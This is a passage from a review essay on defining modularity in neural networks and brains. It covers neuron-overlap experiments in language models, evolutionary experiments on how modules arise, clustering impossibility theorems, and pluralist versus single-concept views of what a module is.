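score = (activity on the original prompt − activity on the alternative) × gradient

where the gradient is how strongly the model's preference for the right answer responds to a small change in that neuron. A neuron gets a high score if it reacts to the difference between the prompts and the answer depends on it. For each task, the researchers kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons that both used by the number that at least one used.

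The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Since the sets were of equal size, two tasks shared roughly 23% of their top neurons if they were in the same domain and about 6% if they weren't. When an algorithm sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap, the groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance. Grouping the tasks by the similarity of their prompts scored at most 0.39. In GPT-2, a much older and smaller model that can't do most of the reasoning tasks, the only division was between language and everything else.

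The researchers then tested whether the models needed these neurons. While a model worked on one task, they replaced the activity of the top neurons for another task with what it would have been on the alternative prompt. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Neurons changed | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
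| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The overall averages were 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 points across them. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

These losses overstate how much the models depended on the neurons, because the replacement activity pushed the models towards a wrong answer. When the researchers instead set the neurons to zero in one of the models, accuracy within a domain fell by only 1.5 to 8.5 points. As before, accuracy fell less in other domains, but the model could do most of the tasks without these neurons.

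The separation also depends on how many neurons we count. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Even with the top 0.1%, tasks in different domains shared far more neurons than two random sets of that size would, which overlap by about 0.05%. The models therefore seem to have a small set of specialised neurons for each domain and many neurons that several domains share.

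Han and colleagues compared the models with the brain only indirectly. They assigned tasks to domains using what neuroscientists already know about each brain network, not new brain recordings, and many of the tasks have never been tested on people in scanners. They argue that modularity may be a general principle of intelligent systems, since it appears in both brains and models despite their very different origins. But the models learned from text that people wrote, so they are not fully independent evidence.

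The study supports a functional definition of modularity, based on which tasks fail when a part is disrupted. It provides no evidence that the neurons form dense clusters, because the researchers did not examine the connections between neurons, and the neurons for different domains lay in many of the same layers. It also provides no evidence that the sets exchange little information or have small interfaces. Two sets with no neurons in common can still constantly send each other information, and Han and colleagues leave to future work how the language neurons pass information to the reasoning neurons. The sets also overlap, so they do not form a partition.

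A negative result from the same method would have been harder to interpret, because a search for neurons can miss modules that are subspaces, as in Saha and colleagues' tanh networks. Measuring subspaces instead of neurons might therefore show more separation in these language models.

### Does selection produce modules?

In their 2005 paper on modularly varying goals, Kashtan and Alon evolved small neural networks as well as logic circuits. The networks took input from an artificial retina four pixels wide and two pixels high, and had to recognise certain patterns on its left and right sides. When the goal was always to detect patterns on both sides ("left and right"), the networks evolved non-modular structures. When the goal alternated between "left and right" and "left or right", they reportedly evolved one module for each side and a small final part that combined the two answers, so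 only the final part had to change when the goal did.

The 2022 team tried to repeat this experiment and got non-modular networks with both fixed and alternating goals, across a wide range of mutation rates, population sizes and selection strategies. They called the replication mostly failed rather than failed because they had left out the logic circuits and used a simpler rule than the original for choosing which networks became parents. They argued that a general effect should not depend on such details. That is reasonable, but without an exact repetition we can't tell whether the original effect is fragile or whether their version of evolution could not find modular networks.

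The team also suggested that alternating goals might not favour modules, because repeatedly switching between the same two goals can select a non-modular network that is good at that particular switch. A modular network would have an advantage only when the new goal is one its ancestors had not evolved under. They therefore proposed drawing goals from a large set that share the same sub-tasks, and rarely, if ever, repeating one.

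Related studies have had mixed results. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) presents a simple mathematical model in which varying goals produce modules and speed up evolution. The model helps explain the effect, but it comes partly from the same researchers and does not repeat the retina experiment. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) describes simulated gene networks whose target pattern of activity kept alternating. Modularity did not increase for any combination of settings, even in a version where only half of the genes were involved in the alternation. These targets were not built from shared sub-tasks in the way the retina goals were, so the result limits the claim that changing goals favour modules but does not refute Kashtan and Alon.

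*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010) offers an explanation of modularity that does not require goals to change over time. In a body with many cell types, the same genes must produce different patterns of activity in different places. Modules may evolve because they allow a new pattern to appear without disrupting the old ones. This explanation fits development better than varying goals do, since an embryo needs all its cell types in every generation.

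There is also some evidence from bacteria. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007) reported that bacteria from more variable environments have more modular metabolisms, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (2013) questioned this finding. Even if the correlation holds, it can't show that varying goals caused the modularity.

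The main rival explanation is that selection favours networks with fewer and shorter connections. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, used almost the same retina task but kept the goal fixed at "left and right". When selection rewarded only performance, the networks evolved to be tangled. When it also favoured fewer and shorter connections, they evolved separate parts for the left and right sides. These networks also adapted faster when the researchers changed the goal once, from "and" to "or". Alternating the goals as well made the networks even more modular. On this account, modules first evolve because selection favours fewer and shorter connections, and they then help networks adapt when goals change.

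Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, again found that connection costs produced modular networks. These networks were also hierarchical, unlike networks without connection costs, which were not hierarchical even when the task was. Two of the researchers had worked on the 2013 study, so this extends the finding but is not an independent replication.

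Penalties on connections can't be the whole explanation for modularity in language models, because ordinary training does not penalize a model for each neuron it uses. Han and colleagues suggest that the pressure toward modularity comes from interference. If the same neurons handle several kinds of reasoning, learning one kind may disturb the others. Their experiments did not test this explanation.

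### How much depends on Q?

The studies of weight masks, the chip and the language models don't use Q, so its defects can't explain their results. Béna and Goodman used Q to describe the wiring, but we can state their main finding just as well by counting connections. In Lange and colleagues' study, Q determined the groups themselves. Maximising Q can find groups in pure noise, so we would expect some disagreement between measures, but noise would not explain why measures of the same kind usually agreed.

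The experiments on selection rely more on Q. Kashtan and Alon and the 2022 team both compared a network's Q with the average Q of randomly rewired networks, which corrects for some of what chance can produce. This correction matters especially when networks are penalized for each connection, because removing connections tends to raise Q whatever the network does. For example, in a six-node network whose parts don't have separate jobs, the highest possible Q is 0 if every pair of nodes is connected, 0.17 if the nodes form a ring, and 0.30 if they form a chain.

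The best evidence in Clune and colleagues' study is therefore the separation between left and right and the faster adaptation to a new goal, rather than the Q score. Béna and Goodman's networks could have a fairly high Q without any division of labour, which makes this kind of evidence more important. A direct test would be to remove the part of a retina network that seems to handle the left side and check whether the network can still recognise patterns on the right.

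## Can one definition serve both organisms and machines?

When researchers applied several criteria to the same network, they often identified different parts as modules. It may not be possible to reconcile the criteria with one definition that meets every reasonable requirement. In the related problem of clustering, or sorting items into natural groups, theorists have proved that some reasonable-looking requirements cannot all be met at once.

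### Three requirements that clash

Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered methods that take the distances between points and return a partition of the points. He proved that no method has all three of these properties:

- *Scale invariance.* Multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't change the partition.
- *Richness.* For every possible partition, there are some distances for which the method returns it.
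- *Consistency.* If we move points in the same group closer together and points in different groups further apart, the partition stays the same.

Three points are enough to show the clash. Richness requires that some distances, say 3, 4 and 5, put all three points in one group, and that others, say 10, 20 and 25, put each point in its own group. Dividing the second set by ten gives 1, 2 and 2.5, which by scale invariance must still produce three groups. But shrinking 3, 4 and 5 to 1, 2 and 2.5 only moves points in the same group closer together, so by consistency these distances must also produce one group. Other numbers lead to the same contradiction, because we can always shrink one set until each distance is smaller than its counterpart in the other.

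For any two of the properties, some natural method has both. Consistency looks like the one to give up. Browet, Hendrickx and Sarlette (2016), in *Incompatibility boundaries for properties of community partitions*, describe four nodes that are all equally connected and form one group. Suppose the connections between nodes 1 and 2 and between nodes 3 and 4 become a hundred times stronger. Only connections inside the group have changed, yet splitting it into two pairs now seems more natural.

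Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, avoided this problem by scoring partitions instead of choosing one. Their version of consistency requires only that such a change doesn't worsen the original partition's score. Another partition's score may improve more and overtake it. One of their scores uses a centre point from each group. It is the average, over all other points, of the distance to the nearest centre divided by the distance to the second nearest, so a lower score means a better partition. For points at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, grouped as {0, 1} and {10, 11}, the score is 0.1. This score has all three properties in their revised form, so Ackerman and Ben-David concluded that Kleinberg's result was largely an artefact of how he stated the problem.

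Browet and colleagues showed that scoring partitions is not enough to make the requirements compatible. Suppose that putting three points in three separate groups scores higher than putting them in one group when the distances between them are 10, 20 and 25. By scale invariance, three groups also score higher at distances of 1, 2 and 2.5. Stretching these distances to 3, 4 and 5 can't lower the score of three groups or raise the score of one, so one group can't be the best partition at those distances either. Ackerman and Ben-David's score avoids this conflict only because it is undefined when every point is its own group. Leaving out that single partition makes the requirements compatible.

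Because of this clash, a scale-invariant measure of modularity can't always tell a tightly integrated whole from a collection of independent elements. If all the elements interact equally, the two cases differ only in the absolute strength of the interactions. There is a good reason to give up scale invariance when measuring information, because a bit is a definite amount. Elements that share a thousandth of a bit are more independent than elements that share a whole bit.

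### Requirements for graphs

Kleinberg's proof does not apply directly to graphs, as van Laarhoven and Marchiori (2013) point out in *Axioms for graph clustering quality functions*. Two nodes may have no connection, and multiplying a weight of zero always gives zero. The rule "every connected piece is one module" has all three of Kleinberg's properties, but it is a poor rule because a connection of weight 0.001 would merge two modules.

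Van Laarhoven and Marchiori therefore added *continuity*, which requires that small changes in the weights change the scores only slightly. They also added *locality*, which requires that changes in one part of a graph don't affect how we group an unconnected part. For example, discovering a protein in yeast shouldn't change how we group unrelated proteins in humans. Their other requirements are scale invariance, richness, the weaker form of consistency, and indifference to the names of the nodes.

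The Q score violates locality. Cutting a chain of four nodes in the middle gives its highest Q, 0.17, while keeping it whole gives 0. If we add a separate chain of three nodes, keeping the first chain whole scores 0.48 and cutting it scores 0.46. Q also violates consistency in its weaker form. Suppose a graph has four nodes and two separate edges. If we group the two ends of one edge together and put each end of the other edge in its own group, Q is 0.125. Deleting the edge between groups should help this partition, but Q falls to 0. The normalised cut violates richness, because no partition can score better than putting the whole graph in one group.

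Van Laarhoven and Marchiori then designed a family of scores that meets all six requirements. Its simplest member is

score = (1/γ) Σ ( s − 1/γ )

where the sum runs over the groups, s is the share of a group's edge ends that belong to internal edges, and γ is a number of at least 2. When γ is 2, a group raises the score only if more than half of its connections, counted by their ends, stay inside. This score separates the cliques in Fortunato and Barthélemy's ring however many there are. It also ranks the sorting of the deck of cards by suit above the other four in the earlier table. So writing down requirements did lead to a better formula.

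But the requirements don't determine γ. The chain of four nodes scores higher as one module when γ is 2 (0.25 against 0.17 for two halves), but higher as two modules when γ is 4 (0.21 against 0.19). Browet and colleagues' own scores also gave sensible results on test graphs only for particular settings. If we exclude partitions with more than one single-node group, one of these scores meets all their requirements even though it ignores every connection that leads out of a group. As *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* observes, most of van Laarhoven and Marchiori's requirements concern how scores respond to changes in a graph, not whether the best partition changes.

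Another theorem by Browet and colleagues applies whatever one means by a module. A continuous, scale-invariant score can't have richness if the decision to split a group depends only on the connections inside it. A group of two nodes has only one such connection, and scale invariance makes its size irrelevant, so we would have to split every pair or none. We can avoid this by comparing the connection with those that lead out of the pair, so whether a part is a module depends on its surroundings.

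The 2022 team hoped that enough conditions would leave few formulas. These results show that a list of conditions can leave no formula, or a family of formulas whose settings somebody has to choose. They don't rule out a general definition of modularity. The theorems concern partitions of points, or of graphs with two-way connections of positive weight, and van Laarhoven and Marchiori left one-way connections, negative weights and overlapping groups to later work. The fruit fly's gap genes have all three. The theorems also don't cover interventions, changes over time or interfaces.

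Another difficulty, which Ackerman and Ben-David mention, is that "clustering" has no agreed meaning against which to check a set of requirements. They settled for checking that clear examples of good measures pass and clear examples of bad ones fail. For modularity, researchers can fall back on Wentworth's acid test and see whether supposed modules behave as people expect.

### Where the requirements pull apart

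The 2022 team scored a system by its best partition and gave the highest score to modules that don't communicate. As an odd result, a completely tangled network gets a perfect score if we add one unit connected to nothing. The best partition puts this unit in one group and the tangle in the other, and no information passes between them.

A measure could instead penalise only communication that the task doesn't need. In Béna and Goodman's task with two digits, each half of the network needs one bit from the other, so only additional bits would lower the score. A system whose separate parts do unrelated tasks could then get a perfect score, and so could a stereo, whose parts are well connected. But this requires knowing the task. A programmer can look up what a network was trained to do, while biologists have to infer what an organ is for, and it may do several things.

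The idea that modules don't depend on what they are made of is harder to reconcile with how selection works, because mutations alter genes and physical connections use resources. Alex Altair holds this view about the nature of agents, and one might expect it to apply to modules too. Rotating the copying network doubled its connections without changing its modules, if we define modules as subspaces. Changing one weight between the inputs and the hidden units affects one output in the original network and both outputs in the rotated one. Evolution could therefore favour one network over the other.

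If these two versions continue training on the same examples with the same settings, using plain gradient descent, the basic method of training networks, their outputs always agree. This is because each update to the rotated network is a rotated copy of the update to the original. Whether physical details matter thus depends on the process that changes the system. A selection theorem could define modules without mentioning the substrate and include the substrate in its assumptions about mutation or cost.

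We could also define modules by a system's architecture, which lies between its material and its behaviour. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, distinguishes four levels for describing a computing system. For example, a computer may multiply two numbers (the computation) by adding partial products (the algorithm), using a processor and a memory (the architecture) made of microchips (the hardware). Modules seem to belong to the architecture, because two systems can compute the same function with differently organised components, and engineers can build the same organisation from different materials.

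The demand for one best partition conflicts with nesting. Ackerman and Ben-David criticized Kleinberg's consistency axiom by drawing six clusters that move together until three larger ones look more natural. A single partition can show only one of these levels, but nested partitions could show both, so part of the clash comes from asking for a single answer. Nested partitions are not enough for the gap genes, whose circuits overlap without one containing another. Allowing any overlap makes the search much harder. Ten elements allow about 10³⁰⁸ collections of overlapping groups, so some collection is even more likely than some partition to look good by chance.

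### Differences between organisms and machines

Long connections in a brain take up space and material, and neighbouring cells tend to suffer the same injuries. The units of a simulated network have no location, and a weight takes the same resources whichever two units it joins. This is a difference between physical and simulated systems rather than between organisms and machines, since chip designers also have to find room for wires.

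Tissue has more ways to pass signals than a map of its connections shows. Piccinini notes that nervous tissue is bathed in fluids that contain hormones, neurotransmitters and other signalling molecules. A hormone can link two organs that have no nerve between them, and its effect depends on which cells have receptors for it. If researchers measure little exchange between two regions of tissue, they may only have failed to measure the right channel. In a layered artificial network, by contrast, signals pass from layer to layer, and researchers can list every route.

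Machines can also contain exact copies of a part. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights to every patch of an image. Kvalsund and Lepperød (2025), in *The Generalist Brain Module*, distinguish sharing weights from repeating only a part's design. If 100 copies of a part have 1,000 weights each, sharing leaves 1,000 weights to train instead of 100,000. Changing one shared weight alters every copy, so by Sternberg's test of separate modifiability the copies are a single module. But each copy has its own input, and we can silence one while the others keep running, so by the ablation test they are 100 modules.

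The cells of a body share a genome much as copies of a module in an artificial neural network can share weights, but experience can change the connections of one neuron without changing those of another. According to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, the outer layer of the brain consists of many nearly identical columns of cells, which can specialise during life depending on their inputs. Copies with shared weights, however, can differ only in their inputs and current activity.

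Brain regions also take part in many different tasks, a pattern cognitive scientists call neural reuse. Some of them have concluded that the brain has no specialised or encapsulated modules, since a region that serves more functions has to take in more kinds of information. Kvalsund and Lepperød suggest that this objection may not apply to Mountcastle's columns, because the columns were never supposed to be specialised. However, scientists dispute how alike the columns are and whether they serve any purpose as units.

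Programmers see reuse as a sign of good modular design. Many parts of a program can share one function because each call has its own inputs and working memory, so the calls don't interfere. Two tasks that need the same brain region at once may not have this protection. Neural reuse is therefore good evidence against modules that each do one job, but weaker evidence against modules with small interfaces. Kvalsund and Lepperød find the same split in AI research, where some people use "module" for a specialist and others for a repeated unit.

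Experiments can also be much more precise in machines than in organisms. Researchers can run a network twice from the same state, change one number the second time, and restore it afterwards. A magnetic pulse affects many brain cells at once, and no brain returns to exactly the same state. According to Wiley and colleagues, changing the activity of one gene can disturb unrelated parts of a cell's machinery, and trial and error is still the only reliable approach to many questions. A definition that uses do(B=b) can be true of a brain even if nobody can carry out the intervention. But most of the direct evidence will come from software, and definitions that identify the same modules there may identify different ones in living tissue.

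### One concept, several concepts or a loose kind

The best argument that modularity has a true name is the history of computation, which Altair uses as a precedent for his own field. In the 1930s, mathematicians defined computation in several very different ways, and the definitions turned out to cover exactly the same functions. Theorists could then study computation without considering what a computer was made of. Altair notes that they worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer.

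Research on modules shows some smaller signs of convergence. Rosas and colleagues proved that two of their kinds of closure are equivalent, and one member of van Laarhoven and Marchiori's family closely resembles the normalised cut. Many of the failures also have causes that researchers can identify and correct, such as rescaled weights or messages counted twice. We would expect this if the existing measures approximated a single concept.

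A critic of Altair's post replied that computation may be the only subject people could formalise so neatly. The critic added that we remember the successes of this approach and forget the many elegant theories that failed. Another reader answered that most experiments fail too, and that information theory and Turing machines both came from thinking about first principles. The critic insisted that such ideas succeed only because scientists then test them. Researchers on modularity don't need to settle this dispute, because they can test a proposed definition on a small network in an afternoon.

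Pluralists hold that "module" names a family of concepts, each suited to a purpose. Their strongest evidence is that the correct way to divide a system into modules can depend on the question being asked. An animal's two legs are separate modules for the purposes of surgery but a single module in the study of natural selection. In the earlier four-unit example, grouping the units by shared input gives different modules than grouping them by shared effect on the output. Further measurement would not resolve either disagreement.

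Someone who believes in a true name can reply that the formula has parameters to set, such as the available changes, the time scale and the inputs. Mutual information also has no value until we choose the variables and their probabilities, yet it is a single concept. This is a good reply to the example of the legs, where the question is the same and only the available changes differ. It is less convincing for Parnas's line-storage module, which exchanges a great deal of information but hides its design well. The amount of information exchanged doesn't measure how well a design decision is hidden, whatever inputs we choose.

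Pluralism has a practical drawback: evidence for one kind of module no longer counts as evidence for another. For example, a network with dense clusters might have no part that researchers could freeze or replace. Pluralists also need some way to judge whether a concept is useful. For cell biology, Wiley and colleagues propose to judge modules by how much they reduce the data needed to train models that predict a cell's responses. They point to the idea of protein domains, which split the problem of predicting protein folding into smaller problems. In their own work, they have successfully used the interface definition in living cells, replacing groups of proteins in signalling networks with formulas that relate input to output.

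The third position is that modules are a loose natural kind. In *Back to the Fodor-modules*, Beaulac (2014) treats the nine features on Fodor's list as a *homeostatic property cluster*, the philosopher Richard Boyd's term for properties that tend to occur together because some underlying mechanism keeps them together. A member of the kind may lack a few of the properties. Some of Fodor's features do seem to support one another. For example, an automatic process is fast partly because it involves no decision about whether to act.

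Beaulac argues mainly that a rich concept is more informative. Some evolutionary psychologists count anything with a specific function as a module, so learning that a process is a module tells them little else about it. He compares this to learning that a substance is a non-metal, which tells us much less than learning that it is oxygen. The comparison supports rich concepts, but not loosely defined ones. Oxygen is a better example of a true name than of a cluster, because chemists define it exactly, by the eight protons in its nucleus, and its other properties follow from that.

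Unlike pluralism, this position makes a testable prediction that the different marks of a module should usually appear together. The evidence from artificial networks is mixed. Béna and Goodman's networks could have fairly separate wiring without separate jobs. But when Clune and colleagues penalized connections, separate wiring, separate jobs and faster adaptation all appeared in the same networks. Pressure to limit connections may be one of the mechanisms that Boyd's account requires. If so, modules could be a natural kind among brains and other physical systems whose wiring uses up resources, while software networks would often have some of the properties without the others.

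Pluralism best fits the current evidence, because the definitions disagree even on small networks that researchers understand well. It would be much less appealing if a single formula, with its terms specified differently for each case, could reproduce the results of the other definitions.

### The candidates compared

The table compares the main candidate definitions against the requirements that have been hardest to meet. "Small interface" means the shortest sufficient message, and "autonomy over time" means disturbances stay where they began.

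| A module is a part with | Clear ends to the scale? | Nesting and overlap? | Ignores irrelevant physical detail? | Allows useful communication? | Measurable in living tissue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense internal connections | No: the top Q for separate pieces depends on their number | Nesting by repetition, but no overlap | No: rescaling weights can change the n-cut | Penalises it, since every outgoing connection counts | Yes, given a map of connections |
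| Low information exchange | At one end: zero bits means no exchange | Nesting by repetition, but no overlap | Partly: rescaling is harmless, but the choice of elements matters | Penalises it, since useful and useless bits count alike | Rarely: it takes many precise interventions |
| Autonomy over time | At one end: zero when disturbances spread evenly | Nesting across time scales, but no overlap | No: the units of measurement affect the score | Yes, if it is weak or slow | Rarely: it takes repeated runs from one state |
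| A small interface | At one end: zero bits when the part makes no difference | Nesting is possible, but overlap needs extra rules | Yes: only differences that affect the answer count | Yes, if a short message is enough | Sometimes, if input and output are known |
| Separate modifiability | No: a part passes or fails | Nesting can fail when modules combine | Partly: the result depends on the available changes | Yes: the amount exchanged doesn't matter | Yes, with suitable experimental factors |
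| A place in the shortest description | No: the length depends on the precision chosen | Overlap is allowed, and nesting needs a further step | Partly: rotation is harmless, but layering matters | Yes: there is no penalty for exchange | Not yet: the method needs every weight |
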